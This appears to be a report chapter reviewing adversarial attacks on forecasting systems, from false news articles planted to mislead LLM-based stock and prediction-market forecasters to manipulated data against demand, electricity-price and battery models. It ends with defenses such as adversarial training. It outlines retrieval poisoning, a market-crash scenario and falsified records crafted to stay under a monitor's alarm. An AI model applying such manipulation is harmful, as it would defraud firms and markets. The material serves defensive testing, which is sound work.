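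Larger models were as easy to mislead as smaller ones once they had read a false article. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested five models from different developers, including Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.6. They ran the models in eight forecasting systems, two of which they rebuilt from published descriptions of leading commercial systems, the AIA Forecaster and xAI's Grok system. When they gave a model one false article directly, it reversed 82% of the stock forecasts and 74% of the prediction-market forecasts that had contradicted the article. Rerunning the stock forecasts without an article reversed 17%. A genuine article given the same way changed 22% of stock decisions, compared with 64% for a false one.

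In practice, the system has to find the article first. The table shows the results for 60 stock questions when each system did its own searching.

| System | Found the article | Opposing forecasts reversed |
|---|---|---|
| One search, one forecast | 17% | 33% |
| AIA Forecaster (10 agents) | 88% | 33% |
| Grok system (8 runs) | 90% | 41% |

The single-search system rarely retrieved the false article, so most of the 33% is ordinary randomness in its case, while for the AIA Forecaster most of it comes from the article. The AIA Forecaster's many agents search in different ways, so at least one usually finds the article, but each agent also reads about 20 other passages, which weaken the article's effect.

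These rates may be lower in live systems. Each archive held only about 3,000 to 4,500 passages, so a false article competed with far fewer passages than it would on the open web. A live system could also look for confirmation, such as a regulator's announcement of the supposed fine, or find a denial from the company.

The attack barely changed average accuracy. On stock questions, forecasts got the direction right 48% of the time without the article and 52% with it. When the article's direction was wrong, accuracy fell from 50% to 15%, and when it was right, accuracy rose from 46% to 86%. The attacker was right about half the time, so the two effects largely cancelled. A firm that tracked only its hit rate would not notice the attack, even though an outsider was choosing its trades. However, the firm would have had little reason to trade on these forecasts in the first place, because their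 accuracy without the article was no better than chance.

The attack was weaker over longer horizons. On a separate set of stock questions, a false article reversed 72% of opposing forecasts for the next 7 days and 54% for the next 30.

### Which safeguards helped against planted news

Models can't reliably tell false news from genuine new reports. When Zhang and Stadie showed four models one passage at a time, the models flagged 98% of the false articles as fabricated, but also 46% of the genuine passages. The supervising model in the AIA Forecaster noted weak sourcing in 29% of attacked runs, but it could replace the agents' average only when its own confidence was high, and it rarely did so.

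Lu and Zhang tested a list of trusted publishers as a defense, limiting the forecaster to the 2,000 most frequent publishers in the archive. This removed the effect of false articles from obscure publishers, but the full effect returned when the articles carried a trusted publisher's name, because the system checked only the label. A firm would need to verify where each article really came from. A filter for machine-written text removed all the attacker's articles in its first test but let most through after the attacker slightly changed how the articles were generated.

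Another defense is to split the evidence, make a separate forecast from each part, and report the median. One false article then affects only one forecast. Lu and Zhang's version almost completely blocked the effect of a single false article, but with five, 52% of forecasts crossed to the attacker's side. The median fails once false articles influence most of the separate forecasts.

Zhang and Stadie combined this approach with a filter that removes passages a model judges to be fabricated. The table gives the percentage of opposing forecasts reversed. Rerunning the undefended system without a false article reversed 9% of them.

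| Planted articles | Split archive | Split archive and filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 invented article | 15.4 | 10.6 |
| 4 versions of an invented story | 38.5 | 10.6 |
| 4 versions of a real story with one fact changed | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| 16 versions of a real story with one fact changed | 25.9 | 17.9 |

The combination worked well against a few articles, but on ordinary days it discarded 39% of the genuine passages it read and changed 29% of decisions. A second run of the undefended system changed 9%. Each forecast took 48 model calls. The combination also requires an archive that the firm controls, because nobody can split the open web into fixed parts. The result for sixteen articles comes from 42 questions, so the true rate could be well above or below 17.9%.

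### The Black Tuesday argument

Could an attack on forecasters crash a whole market? Hofweber, Bergl and colleagues (2025), in *The Black Tuesday Attack*, argue that it could. The paper contains no experiments. Its argument runs as follows:

1. An attacker trains a surrogate forecaster on public data. The attacker then finds small changes to the prices of a few easily moved shares that make the surrogate forecast a steep fall in the Nasdaq index.
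2. The attacker buys and sells those shares until their real prices match the plan.
3. Investment firms' forecasters learned from similar data, so they also forecast a fall.
4. The firms sell, or their programs sell automatically.
5. The selling lowers the index, which makes the forecast look correct and leads to more selling.

Every record in this attack is true, as with the rival who buys up a shop's stock, so comparing data feeds would not reveal it. The forecast also comes true, so the defender cannot catch the attack by checking forecasts against outcomes, as defenders usually can.

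**Altering the prices.** A common rule of thumb for market impact, the effect of a trade on the price, is

price change ≈ daily volatility × √(size of trade / daily trading volume).

For a share with a daily volatility of 2%, moving the price by 0.5% takes trades worth about a sixteenth of a day's volume. This is $1.25 million for a share that trades $20 million a day, and $625 million for one that trades $10 billion. The attacker needs this money up front, but gets much of it back by reversing the trades later. Hofweber and colleagues therefore limit the attack to shares whose prices can be moved with little money. Those shares usually have little weight in the index, so the attack works only if forecasters react strongly to them anyway. They suggest that some small companies may be good predictors of the index, but don't test this.

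Competing traders make the attacker's plan harder to carry out. If the attacker pushes a share's price above what other traders think it is worth, they sell, and the attacker has to keep buying to hold the price. Meanwhile, other shares in the index also move. Hofweber and colleagues propose recalculating the plan after every step and trying again if it fails. They acknowledge that nobody has properly studied this kind of attack.

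In the slope attacks on N-HiTS, the attacker had the model's gradients and could alter every price by up to 2%, but the strongest downward attack only turned a gently rising forecast trend into an almost flat one. An attacker who can move the prices of only a few small companies' shares, and must rely on a surrogate model, would probably change the forecast less. Other models may be more sensitive, but producing a confident forecast of a crash would require a much larger change than any these experiments achieved.

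Firms' trading models draw on some of the same public price data, which helps attacks transfer between them. But the best evidence for transfer between trading models comes from networks that one team trained on the same data. Real firms forecast over horizons from milliseconds to months, and many buy private data. Competition also gives them a reason to build different models, because a signal that everyone trades on soon stops being profitable. Transfer between firms' models would be more plausible if many firms used the same pretrained model.

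Falling prices can cause more selling, which lowers prices further. Suppose every 1% fall in the index causes enough selling to lower it by a further k%. An initial fall of 1% then grows to 1/(1 − k)% in total. With k = 0.5 the total is 2%, with k = 0.9 it is 10%, and with k at 1 or more the fall doesn't stop by itself. Hofweber and colleagues' argument depends on a high value of k, but they don't estimate it. Some investors do sell because prices have fallen, and Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research on how AI traders could coordinate to exploit them. Other investors buy when a share looks cheap compared with the company's profits, which lowers k.

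Circuit breakers also interrupt the process. US exchanges stop all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close, do so again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. The pause gives people time to look for the cause. Hofweber and colleagues reply that investors may accept the fall as justified, since nothing would point to manipulation. But a large fall without bad news is a reason to suspect manipulation, and bargain hunters have a reason to buy. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss the same afternoon. A 5% fall would not trigger a circuit breaker but would still be very costly.

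Manipulating share prices is illegal in the United States. Hofweber and colleagues consider this a minor obstacle for a hostile state, and the threat of prosecution probably would not deter one. The law still makes the attack harder, because brokers and exchanges keep records of who traded, and regulators can freeze accounts. Repeated attempts would leave more evidence. The law is a stronger deterrent for someone attacking a single share for profit, since investigators can look for whoever bet that its price would fall.

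Hofweber and colleagues think an attack on a single company is easier and more likely than one on a whole market. This version of the argument is more convincing because the attack needs less capital, only some of the share's traders have to react, and the attacker has an obvious way to profit. A market crash requires every step to work at about the same time, and nobody has shown the whole chain working even in a simulation. A useful experiment would put several different trading programs in an artificial market where their orders move prices, then measure k with and without an attack.

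### Real cases

False text has moved real market prices. In April 2013 a hacker used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and Xie and colleagues note that the US stock market lost $136 billion within 60 seconds. Zhang and Stadie cite two other cases. In 2021 a fake press release about a partnership with Walmart raised the price of the cryptocurrency Litecoin by about 30% before Walmart denied it. In 2015 a false takeover offer for the cosmetics company Avon raised its share price by 20%, and US regulators froze the profits from the scheme.

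There is no evidence in any of these cases that the attacker designed the text for a particular forecasting model, and the false reports would have misled people too. Spoofing is closer to the attacks in this section because its targets include trading programs that read the order book, but traders were spoofing before anyone used a network's gradients to compute fake orders.

None of the studies above documents a real attack that used computed perturbations against a trading model. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because computed orders could pass for ordinary spoofing, and a firm that lost money might never learn why or might keep the attack secret. A trading firm's tester should therefore start with familiar kinds of false news and fake orders, then use computed attacks to measure how much more damage a skilled attacker could do.

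## From a wrong forecast to a costly decision in supply and production

A wrong forecast costs a shop money only if it leads the shop to order too much or too little. Decision loss is the money a firm loses by acting on a forecast altered by an attack instead of the original one. To compute it, a tester runs both forecasts through the firm's ordering or scheduling rule, calculates what each decision would cost at actual demand or prices, and subtracts the original forecast's cost from the altered one's. Forecast error is a poor substitute for decision loss, and the attack that causes the larger error can cause the smaller loss.

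### Ordering fresh stock for one day

Suppose a shop sells a product that it can't keep overnight. Daily demand follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20, and the forecaster predicts this correctly. The shop buys each unit for $6, sells it for $10 and clears leftovers at $4, so each unit it runs short costs $4 in lost profit and each surplus unit costs $2. If it orders Q units and demand is D, the average cost of these mismatches is

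C(Q) = 4 · E[max(D − Q, 0)] + 2 · E[max(Q − D, 0)],

where E means the average over all possible levels of demand.

One more unit saves $4 if a customer wants it and wastes $2 if nobody does. The expected saving and waste balance when the chance of selling the unit is one in three, since 1/3 × $4 equals 2/3 × $2. For this distribution, that happens at an order of 108.6 units. Even when the forecast is right, the cost then averages $43.6 a day because demand is still random.

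The table shows what happens when an attacker moves the whole forecast up or down and the shop adjusts its order to match.

| Forecast moved by | Order | Average daily cost | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 108.6 | $43.6 | – |
| +6 | 114.6 | $45.5 | $1.9 |
| −6 | 102.6 | $45.7 | $2.0 |
| +20 | 128.6 | $61.3 | $17.7 |
| −20 | 88.6 | $66.8 | $23.2 |

The six surplus units cost the shop less than $2, not the $12 it would lose if all of them went unsold at $2 each, because it sells some of them on busy days. Near the best order, those sales almost pay for the waste. The loss is roughly 0.055 times the square of the shift. This factor is half the combined $6 cost times the probability density of demand at the best order, which is about 0.018 per unit. A shift of 20 is 3.3 times as large as a shift of 6 but costs about ten times as much.

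The direction of the shift matters more as the shift grows. When the order is far too high, each further unit wastes nearly $2, and when it is far too low, each missing unit loses nearly $4. The load-forecasting attacks by Chen and colleagues had a similar imbalance, since low forecasts led to power cuts while high ones only wasted money.

An attacker can also do harm without changing the central forecast. If false data makes the forecaster predict a standard deviation of 40 instead of 20, the shop orders 117.2 units and its average cost rises to $47.4. This loss of $3.8 is twice the loss from raising the forecast by 6. A test that scored only the central forecast would not detect the attack.

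These figures are averages. On a day when demand is 120, the inflated order of 114.6 saves the shop $24, so a tester needs many days of data, or a good estimate of the demand distribution, to measure the average effect.

An attacker can gain more than the shop loses. A supplier who earns $1 a unit makes an extra $6 a day from the inflated order, while the shop loses $1.90 and probably attributes the loss to chance.

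### Orders that were wrong before the attack

Small shifts cost little only if the original order was close to the best one. Suppose the shop ignores its costs and orders the central forecast of 100 units, for an average cost of $47.9 a day. An attacker who raises the forecast by 6 units then saves the shop $3.9 a day, because 106 is closer to the best order. Lowering the forecast by 6 units adds $8.1 a day to its costs, four times as much as in the table.

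Marik, Saha and Chatterjee (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used this simple ordering rule to compare seven forecasters on Walmart's food sales in California, with no attacker involved. With a surplus cost of 1 and a shortage cost of 5 per unit, a convolutional network had the lowest average cost, 3.674 per item per day, against 3.704 for an LSTM, although the LSTM had smaller errors on both of the usual accuracy measures. The LSTM was cheaper when the shortage cost was 2, so the better network depended on the shop's costs. *Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs* (2026) reports that in simulations of spare-parts stock, too, the most accurate models did not necessarily have the lowest total cost.

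With all seven forecasters, orders met at most 63% of demand, which is very low when a shortage costs five times as much as a surplus. Under the same ordering rule, an attack that inflated these forecasts would probably save money. That result would come from the ordering rule, so a firm with a sensible rule could not use it to judge its own exposure. A tester should use the rule the firm actually follows, including its safety stock.

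### Faking a supermarket's weekend sales

Naveiro (2021), in *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models*, designed an attack that targets a stocking decision rather than the forecast behind it. In the example, a supermarket records daily sales of one product and decides on day 70 how much to stock for the following Friday to Sunday. Its forecaster is a Bayesian model rather than a deep network. The model keeps a probability distribution for the level, trend and weekly pattern of sales and updates it every day. The supermarket chooses the stock that maximises expected profit, which is 136 units when the sales records are accurate.

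The attacker is an insider who knows the model, the supermarket's profit calculation and the true sales figures, and who can falsify the last three weeks of records. The aim is to reduce the stock to 116 units or fewer. (Naveiro describes this as a cut of at least 20%, but 20 units is about 15% of 136.)

The insider also has to get past a monitor. Each day the supermarket divides the probability that its model gave to that day's sales by the probability from an alternative model. A ratio H below 1 means the alternative predicted better. The monitor then combines recent days into a running score,

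V_t = H_t · min(1, V_{t−1}),

and raises an alarm if V falls below a threshold. If H is 0.5 on four days in a row, for example, V falls to 0.5, 0.25, 0.13 and 0.06, so a run of slightly surprising days can trigger the alarm as well as one very surprising day.

Naveiro used a random search to find false sales figures that brought the stock down to 116 while keeping the lowest value of V as high as possible. The resulting attack lowered the recorded sales gradually over three weekends. The model adapted to each weak weekend before the next, weaker one, and V stayed close to its values on the true data.

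A second search looked for the smallest change, measured by the L2 norm, that would also cut the stock to 116. The change it found lowered V enough to trigger the alarm, so it was easier to detect than a larger change that followed the pattern expected under the model. Most attacks on deep forecasters limit the size of changes in the same way, and those limits may be a poor guide to which attacks a firm would catch.

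The study doesn't report the loss in money, which can't exceed the supermarket's profit margin on 20 units, or $80 at the $4 margin in the earlier example. It also covers only one product and one decision, and assumes an attacker with complete knowledge. Unlike this model, a deep network with fixed weights doesn't learn from each weekend, so a gradual decline might work less well against it, at least until the firm refits it.

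Naveiro's other example is a yes-or-no decision, in which a shift in the forecast matters only if it crosses a threshold. An advertisement costs 100 to place and earns 0.95 per visitor, so it is worth placing only if the company expects more than about 105 visitors. The forecast without an attack was about 80. Raising it to 104 does no harm, but raising it to 106 makes the company place the advertisement and lose about 24 (100 minus 0.95 × 80). Naveiro's attacker crossed the threshold by adding a few fake visits in each of the last 20 periods before the decision.

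### Tests on demand forecasters

An attacker who poisons the training data can control the forecast for one chosen future order without damaging the model's overall performance. *Manipulating Supply Chain Demand Forecasting With Targeted Poisoning Attacks*, a 2023 article, studies this attack on linear regression.

For example, suppose a shop forecasts weekly sales using a regression on calendar variables only, with a separate weight for Christmas week. If someone adds 20 units to the recorded sales of every past Christmas week, that weight rises by 20 and the others stay the same, so the next Christmas forecast is 20 units too high and the forecasts for the other 51 weeks are unaffected. The shop would find nothing wrong if it checked its average error in the autumn. A deep network shares weights between cases, so it is less clear how precisely an attacker could target particular forecasts.

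There is little evidence on deep demand forecasters. The tests of pretrained forecasters on retail sales measured forecast errors but did not calculate the resulting orders. In *The Dark Side of Digital Twins*, Homaei, González Morales and colleagues (2025) attacked an LSTM that predicts water consumption for a Spanish supply network. Gradient attacks made its forecasts less accurate, as did a method that adapts its perturbations as it runs to make them harder to detect. However, water demand is very different from retail sales, and lower accuracy does not necessarily mean higher costs.

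The word "adversarial" in a title or heading can also mislead. *Contextual Deconvolution for Variance-Stable Demand Sensing* (2026) describes an adversarial test on 50 Walmart products, but the test deletes 30% to 70% of the event labels from the promotion calendar at random, rather than choosing deletions to do harm. The comparison model, XGBoost, uses boosted trees rather than a deep network. The new method's error hardly changed, going from 1.027 to 1.018, but the method had little accuracy to lose, since forecasting zero every day normally scores 1 on this scale. The deletions did raise the average number of events it detected per product from 1.9 to 54.2, because it attributed unexplained jumps in sales to other dates.

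The closest test of a deep network on a stocking problem comes from mobile phone networks, where an operator must reserve capacity before it knows the traffic. In *On the Effects of Online Black-Box Attacks against Mobile Network Capacity Forecasters*, Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil trained convolutional networks to choose the capacity directly. Under their cost measure, any shortfall, however small, incurs a penalty of about 1, while the penalty for surplus is proportional to its size. A narrow band just above actual traffic also carries a steep penalty, so the networks learn to reserve some spare capacity.

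The attacker can raise or lower only the newest traffic reading, by 10% of peak traffic. At each step, the attacker estimates the next traffic value, queries the neural network with the raised, lowered and unchanged readings, and keeps the one that would cost the operator most. An attacker could raise traffic by using more devices, or lower it by disconnecting devices that are normally active.

| | Milan | 5G dataset |
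|---|---|---|
| Average change in forecast | 21% | 17% |
| Cost before attack | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Cost under attack | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Shortfalls before attack | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| Shortfalls under attack | 10.5% | 4.4% |

The attack moved the forecasts by similar amounts in both datasets, but the cost rose almost twice as much in Milan. Miermont and colleagues trace most of the difference to the forecasts before the attack. Many of those in Milan were only just above actual traffic, so a small change turned them into shortfalls. Each shortfall costs about 1, and the extra shortfalls explain roughly two thirds of the gap between the datasets. The attack did more harm than changes of the same size in random directions.

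The harm was greatest for the next forecast and faded over the following five, as the false readings left the six-value window. When Miermont and colleagues retrained the networks on attacked data, random changes did more lasting damage than computed ones. With changes of 20% of the peak, retraining on random changes raised the later cost on clean data by 0.25, while retraining on an attack that used good traffic estimates raised it by 0.02. If a firm retrains its forecaster on attacked data, an evasion attack may therefore act as a weak poisoning attack.

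A retailer could repeat this experiment with its own sales and cost data. None of the studies discussed here does this, so estimates of what an attack on a deep retail forecaster would cost are still guesses.

### Electricity prices and factory schedules

The evidence is better for factories that plan production around electricity prices. A plant that can store its product saves money by producing more when electricity is cheap, which is called demand response. It has to plan before the next day's prices are known, so it relies on a forecast. Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, traced the effect of altered forecasts on the electricity bill.

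Kortmann and Cramer's network predicts all 24 hourly German electricity prices for the next day. Its inputs are that day's official forecasts of demand, solar power, and onshore and offshore wind, plus the previous day's prices. It has two convolutional layers and one linear layer, with 374,000 parameters. They trained it on data from 2023 and 2024 and kept November 2024 for testing.

The attacker has the network's parameters and can change every input by up to ε, measured roughly in standard deviations. Both attacks take ten gradient-sign steps. The untargeted attack pushes the forecast away from the network's own clean forecast, with a little random noise added to the reference so that the search can start. The other attack pulls the forecast towards a mirror image of itself,

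target = μ − 3 · (y − μ),

where y is the clean forecast for an hour and μ is the day's average. If the average is €80, an hour forecast at €60 gets a target of €140, and an hour forecast at €100 gets a target of €20. The idea is to make the plant buy power when it is expensive. After each attack, Kortmann and Cramer removed impossible values, such as solar power at night.

The main process model is a plant that normally uses 1 megawatt and must use exactly 24 megawatt-hours a day. It can drop to half power, and its maximum power is 5% to 50% above normal, depending on its spare capacity. Its storage holds three hours of output and must be half full at the start and end of each day. An optimiser picks the cheapest schedule at forecast prices, and Kortmann and Cramer then calculate what that schedule costs at actual prices.

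Without an attack, flexible production cut the November bill by 3.2% for the plant with 5% spare capacity and by 8.3% for the one with 50%. The main result is the share of this saving that survives:

share kept = (steady cost − cost under attack) / (steady cost − cost without attack),

where the steady cost is the bill for running at constant power. If steady running costs 100 and the clean schedule costs 91.7, a schedule that costs 92.5 under attack keeps about 90% of the saving.

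The untargeted attack moved the price forecast two to three times as far as the mirror attack but did less financial harm. At ε = 0.1, plants kept 90% to 95% of their savings under the untargeted attack and about 90% under the mirror attack. At ε = 0.5, they kept more than 70% under the untargeted attack, while the mirror attack eliminated the savings. Plants with more spare capacity lost more money, but they lost a similar share of their savings until the attacks became very large.

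Kortmann and Cramer treat 0.1 as the largest budget that a person might miss, based on plots of one day's altered inputs. But operators see only the altered inputs, not the originals, so they might also miss somewhat larger changes. The 90% figure depends heavily on the 0.1 limit.

They also modelled four real types of electrolysis plant. The table shows the results for November 2024 under the mirror attack. The percentages are shares of the plant's normal saving.

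| Plant | Saving without attack | Lost at ε = 0.1 | Lost at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 (4%) | €60,400 (75%) |
| Chlorine | €9,000 | €600 (7%) | €8,000 (89%) |
| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 (6%) | €401,500 (132%) |
| Hydrogen | €896,000 | €40,900 (5%) | €785,500 (88%) |

€40,900 is about 0.6% of the hydrogen plant's monthly bill. A manager could easily overlook that amount, but if it recurred every month, it would add up to almost half a million euros a year.

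The attack would probably do less harm in most months than in November. Kortmann and Cramer repeated the test for each month of 2024, retraining the network each time. In summer, solar power makes midday prices so much lower than evening prices that the mirror attack couldn't reverse the pattern, and flexible production still saved money at ε = 0.5. In winter, the attack eliminated almost all the savings at the same ε. A firm that tested its forecaster only in July would therefore greatly underestimate the harm an attack could do in winter.

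The study does not compare the attacks with random errors of the same size, so ordinary noise might cause part of the same loss. The German market also moved from hourly to quarter-hourly prices in October 2025, so a plant now plans with 96 prices a day, and the attacks may work differently on them.

### Why the larger error did less harm

The factory's bill is the sum of price times consumption over the day, Σ P_t·p_t. If an attack adds the same amount k to every forecast price, the optimiser sees

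Σ (P_t + k)·p_t = Σ P_t·p_t + k · Σ p_t.

The plant must use 24 megawatt-hours under any schedule, so the last term is always 24k. This term changes the forecast cost of every schedule by the same amount, so the cheapest schedule stays the cheapest. The untargeted attack tended to raise or lower the whole day's prices together, which caused a large forecast error but barely changed the schedule.

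For example, a plant might have to use 2 megawatt-hours over two hours, running at between 0.5 and 1.5 megawatts. The true prices are €60 per megawatt-hour in the first hour and €100 in the second, and the clean forecast is exactly right. Running at a steady 1 megawatt would cost €160.

| Forecast prices | Error in each hour | Power chosen (MW) | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| €60, €100 | €0 | 1.5, 0.5 | €140 |
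| €110, €150 | €50 | 1.5, 0.5 | €140 |
| €79, €81 | €19 | 1.5, 0.5 | €140 |
| €81, €79 | €21 | 0.5, 1.5 | €180 |

An error of €50 in the same direction in both hours costs nothing, but errors of €21 in opposite directions cost €40. The last two rows also show that the loss changes in jumps. The optimiser solves a linear problem, and the best solution normally lies at a corner of the set of possible schedules, so price changes affect the schedule only when they are large enough to make a different corner the cheapest. Kortmann and Cramer confirmed that the mirror attack changed more of the variables that define the chosen corner than the untargeted attack did.

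They explain the weak effect of the untargeted attack by comparing it to scaling all the prices, but the attack is closer to adding a constant to them. Doubling every price leaves the best schedule unchanged for any plant that minimises its electricity bill, whereas adding a constant does so only if total consumption is fixed. The efficiency of some of the electrolysis processes depends on how hard the plant runs, so higher prices overall also give the plant a reason to choose a more efficient schedule. A shop's total order rises and falls with the forecast, so it lacks the protection that fixed consumption gives a plant.

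### Attacking the decision itself

Kortmann and Cramer argue that tests should build the scheduling problem into the attack. The mirror attack does this only roughly. It is designed to reverse the daily pattern of prices but ignores a plant's storage and power limits, so an attack designed for a specific plant might cost it more. The 90% figure therefore reflects only two fairly simple attacks, and a better attack could reduce it.

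The obvious method, following the gradient of the final cost, doesn't work where that gradient is zero. In the two-hour example, it is zero almost everywhere because a tiny change in the forecast doesn't change the schedule. The average stocking cost also has a zero gradient at the best order, because the cost is lowest there, but in that case the tester can try raising and lowering the forecast.

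*Adversarial Attacks on Demand Side Management of a Grid-Scale Battery Storage* (Cramer, 2024) describes an attack on a battery that buys power when it expects low prices and sells when it expects high ones. The attacker doesn't know the price forecaster or the trading program, and the trading program's flat slope provides no useful gradients. The attacker therefore trains a single surrogate network to predict the battery's trades directly from forecasts of electricity demand minus wind and solar supply, the kind of data that is public. This network is smooth, so its gradients are useful. A single gradient-sign step then alters the inputs to push the trades towards their historical average, because a battery that trades at a constant rate can't profit from price differences.

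Cramer ran the attack on every day of 2019. When the battery used either of two neural networks to forecast prices, its profits fell quickly as the attack budget grew and turned into losses. Its profits fell more slowly with LASSO, a linear model that keeps its weights small, but it also earned much less with LASSO when there was no attack.

Batteries may be easier to harm than factories, which would weaken this apparently strong support for attacks aimed at decisions. A battery makes all its money from price differences, while a factory has to buy its power anyway. Cramer's *Adversarial Data in Demand Side Management*, a 2023 conference abstract, tested a battery and a chlorine plant against an attack designed only to change the price forecast as much as possible. The financial losses were considerable, particularly for the battery. Separating the effect of the attack's aim from the battery's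 vulnerability would require running both kinds of attack on the same battery with the same budget.

Decision-based attacks are most useful when the decision depends on a pattern, such as which hours are cheapest. For the shop's single order, an attack that pushes the forecast as low as possible already comes close to causing the worst decision. In both cases, the tester can run a random search, which needs no gradients, on the firm's real forecasting and ordering software and score each change to the data by the cost of the resulting decision. An outside attacker would rarely have that software, so this test measures what a well-informed insider could do.

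### Do the errors spread to suppliers?

A shop that bases its orders on a wrong forecast passes the error on to its supplier. Orders often vary more than customer demand, and the variation tends to grow further up the supply chain. *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025) calls this the bullwhip effect and measures it as the variance of orders divided by the variance of demand. *Mitigating Transient Bullwhip Effects Under Imperfect Demand Forecasts* (2024) lists forecast errors among the main causes of the effect.

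Suppose a shop sells 100 units of a non-perishable product each day and holds enough stock for four days of forecast demand. An attacker raises the forecast from 100 to 106 for one day. The shop's stock target rises from 400 to 424, so it orders 124 units that day, 100 to replace what it sold and 24 to reach the new target. The next day the forecast returns to 100, and the shop orders only 76.

If the supplier also holds four days of stock and forecasts demand from the average of its last five orders, it orders 143 units from the factory on the first day and 57 on the second. Smaller swings follow when the two unusual orders drop out of the average. A 6% error in the shop's forecast therefore causes a 43% jump in factory orders, although customers bought the same amount throughout. The supplier could avoid this by forecasting from the shop's sales instead of its orders, unless the attacker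 altered those sales records.

Central buying can also turn small losses into large ones. Suppose a chain has 100 shops like the one in the first example, with independent demand and a standard deviation of 20 each. If each shop orders for itself, an attacker who raises every forecast by 6 units adds about $190 a day to the chain's costs. If the chain instead stocks all the shops from one warehouse, at the same costs per unit, high demand at some shops partly offsets low demand at others. The standard deviation of total demand is then only 200, and the normal daily cost falls from about $4,360 to $436. But the forecast errors are all in the same direction, so they add up to 600 units, or three standard deviations. The attack now adds about $940 a day, or $1,620 if it lowers the forecasts instead.

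Real shops share weather and holidays, so fluctuations in their demand cancel out less than in this calculation, and the contrast would be smaller. The calculation still supports a claim by Marik and colleagues that errors at a distribution centre do disproportionate harm to the stores it supplies. They describe a simulation of such a network but give no figures for it.

*Mitigating Transient Bullwhip Effects Under Imperfect Demand Forecasts* notes that customers who suspect a shortage inflate their orders, and that suppliers sometimes respond to uncertain forecasts by overstocking. An attack that lowers a forecast could therefore cause a shortage and then excess orders. None of the studies discussed here has traced a computed attack from one firm's data to its suppliers, so the size of the effect in a real supply chain is unknown. A retailer could get a first estimate by recomputing its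 past orders with and without the false data and sending both versions to its largest supplier's planning team.

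## Training a forecaster to resist altered inputs

The two main ways to make forecasts less sensitive to altered inputs are adversarial training, which fits the network to data that an attack has already altered, and randomised smoothing, which averages forecasts over many noisy copies of the data. The published gains in robustness range from large to negligible, and both methods can make forecasts less accurate when the data has not been altered.

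### Training on the worst change

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that give the smallest average error on past data. Adversarial training looks for the parameters that give the smallest average error after an attack:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here x is a past window, y is what happened next, S is the set of changes the budget allows, and L measures the error. The developer can use the true y because the training data is old. The training loop has five steps:

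1. Take a batch of past windows and the values that followed them.
2. Attack each window, using the network's current parameters.
3. Compute the network's errors on the altered windows, compared with the true values.
4. Adjust the parameters slightly to reduce those errors.
5. Take the next batch and compute new attacks, because the old ones were designed for the network as it was before the adjustment.

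Each attack step and each parameter update takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, so training against a ten-step attack takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. Developers can save time by starting from a trained network and attacking only a small share of the windows, or by perturbing a hidden layer instead of the inputs, as Adv-ALSTM does.

A linear forecaster's worst error is its clean error plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights, because the attacker pushes the forecast further in the direction in which it was already wrong. That sum is 3 for the thirty-day forecaster and 1 for a plain 30-day average. Suppose the clean error is 4 units for the thirty-day forecaster and 9 units for the average, which lags behind trends.

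| Budget (units a day) | Worst error, thirty-day forecaster | Worst error, plain average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 9 |
| 1 (a normal correction) | 7 | 10 |
| 2.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 15 (the most the shop's software lets through) | 49 | 24 |

The choice of budget therefore determines which forecaster training favours. A budget of 1 would favour the one that follows the trend, and a budget of 15 would favour the one that mostly ignores it. The same applies to deep networks, so it makes sense to train them at several budgets and compare the results. The kind of change also matters, because training on small changes to sales does not expose a network to false promotions.

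### Attacks limited by an alarm

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (Anand and Pappas, April 2026) lets the attacker make any change that would not set off an alarm, instead of limiting the size of the change. Anand and Pappas used Spacetime, a state-space forecaster, to predict one customer's electricity use 12 hours ahead from the previous 84 hours.

Anand and Pappas tried two alarms for altered inputs. The first uses an autoencoder and goes off when the decoded window of data differs too much from the original. They set it to give four or five false alarms a month. The second goes off when new readings are too far from earlier forecasts, and gives two or three false alarms a year. The attack follows the gradient of the forecast error and stops just before the alarm would sound. After normal training, Anand and Pappas attacked 1,000 windows, about 3% of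 the data, and trained the network further on the altered windows.

The reported error under attack, divided by attack size, is up to 10% lower than with adversarial training that limits the size of the attack.

| Limit used in training | Error, no attack | Size of attack | Error under attack | Error divided by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder alarm | 46.4 | 634 | 224.9 | 0.35 |
| Forecast-error alarm | 46.2 | 236 | 107.9 | 0.46 |
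| Size limit | 46.4 | 397 | 153.9 | 0.39 |

The 10% is the difference between 0.35 and 0.39, but the network trained with the autoencoder alarm faced a much larger attack, so its ordinary error of 46 is divided by a larger number. Subtracting the ordinary error first removes the advantage, giving 0.28 for the autoencoder alarm, 0.26 for the forecast-error alarm and 0.27 for the size limit. The results also do not include a figure for the original network under attack.

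Results on three other datasets do compare the networks before and after adversarial training, using the autoencoder alarm and attacks of the same size.

| Dataset | Error, no attack | Error under attack | Error added by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.0121 → 0.0127 | 0.0692 → 0.0655 | 0.057 → 0.053 |
| River flow | 10.62 → 7.35 | 12.06 → 10.10 | 1.44 → 2.75 |
| US births | 379.1 → 366.1 | 380.3 → 367.2 | 1.2 → 1.1 |

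The error under attack fell by 5%, 16% and 3%. On river flow, all of the improvement came from better forecasts on unaltered data, and the error added by the attack nearly doubled. On births, the attack had almost no effect even on the original network. The attack seriously damaged the original network's forecasts only on traffic, and training removed about 8% of that damage. Each figure comes from just 50 test windows. A fairer comparison would also give the original network the same amount of extra training on unaltered data, since that alone might explain the better forecasts on such data.

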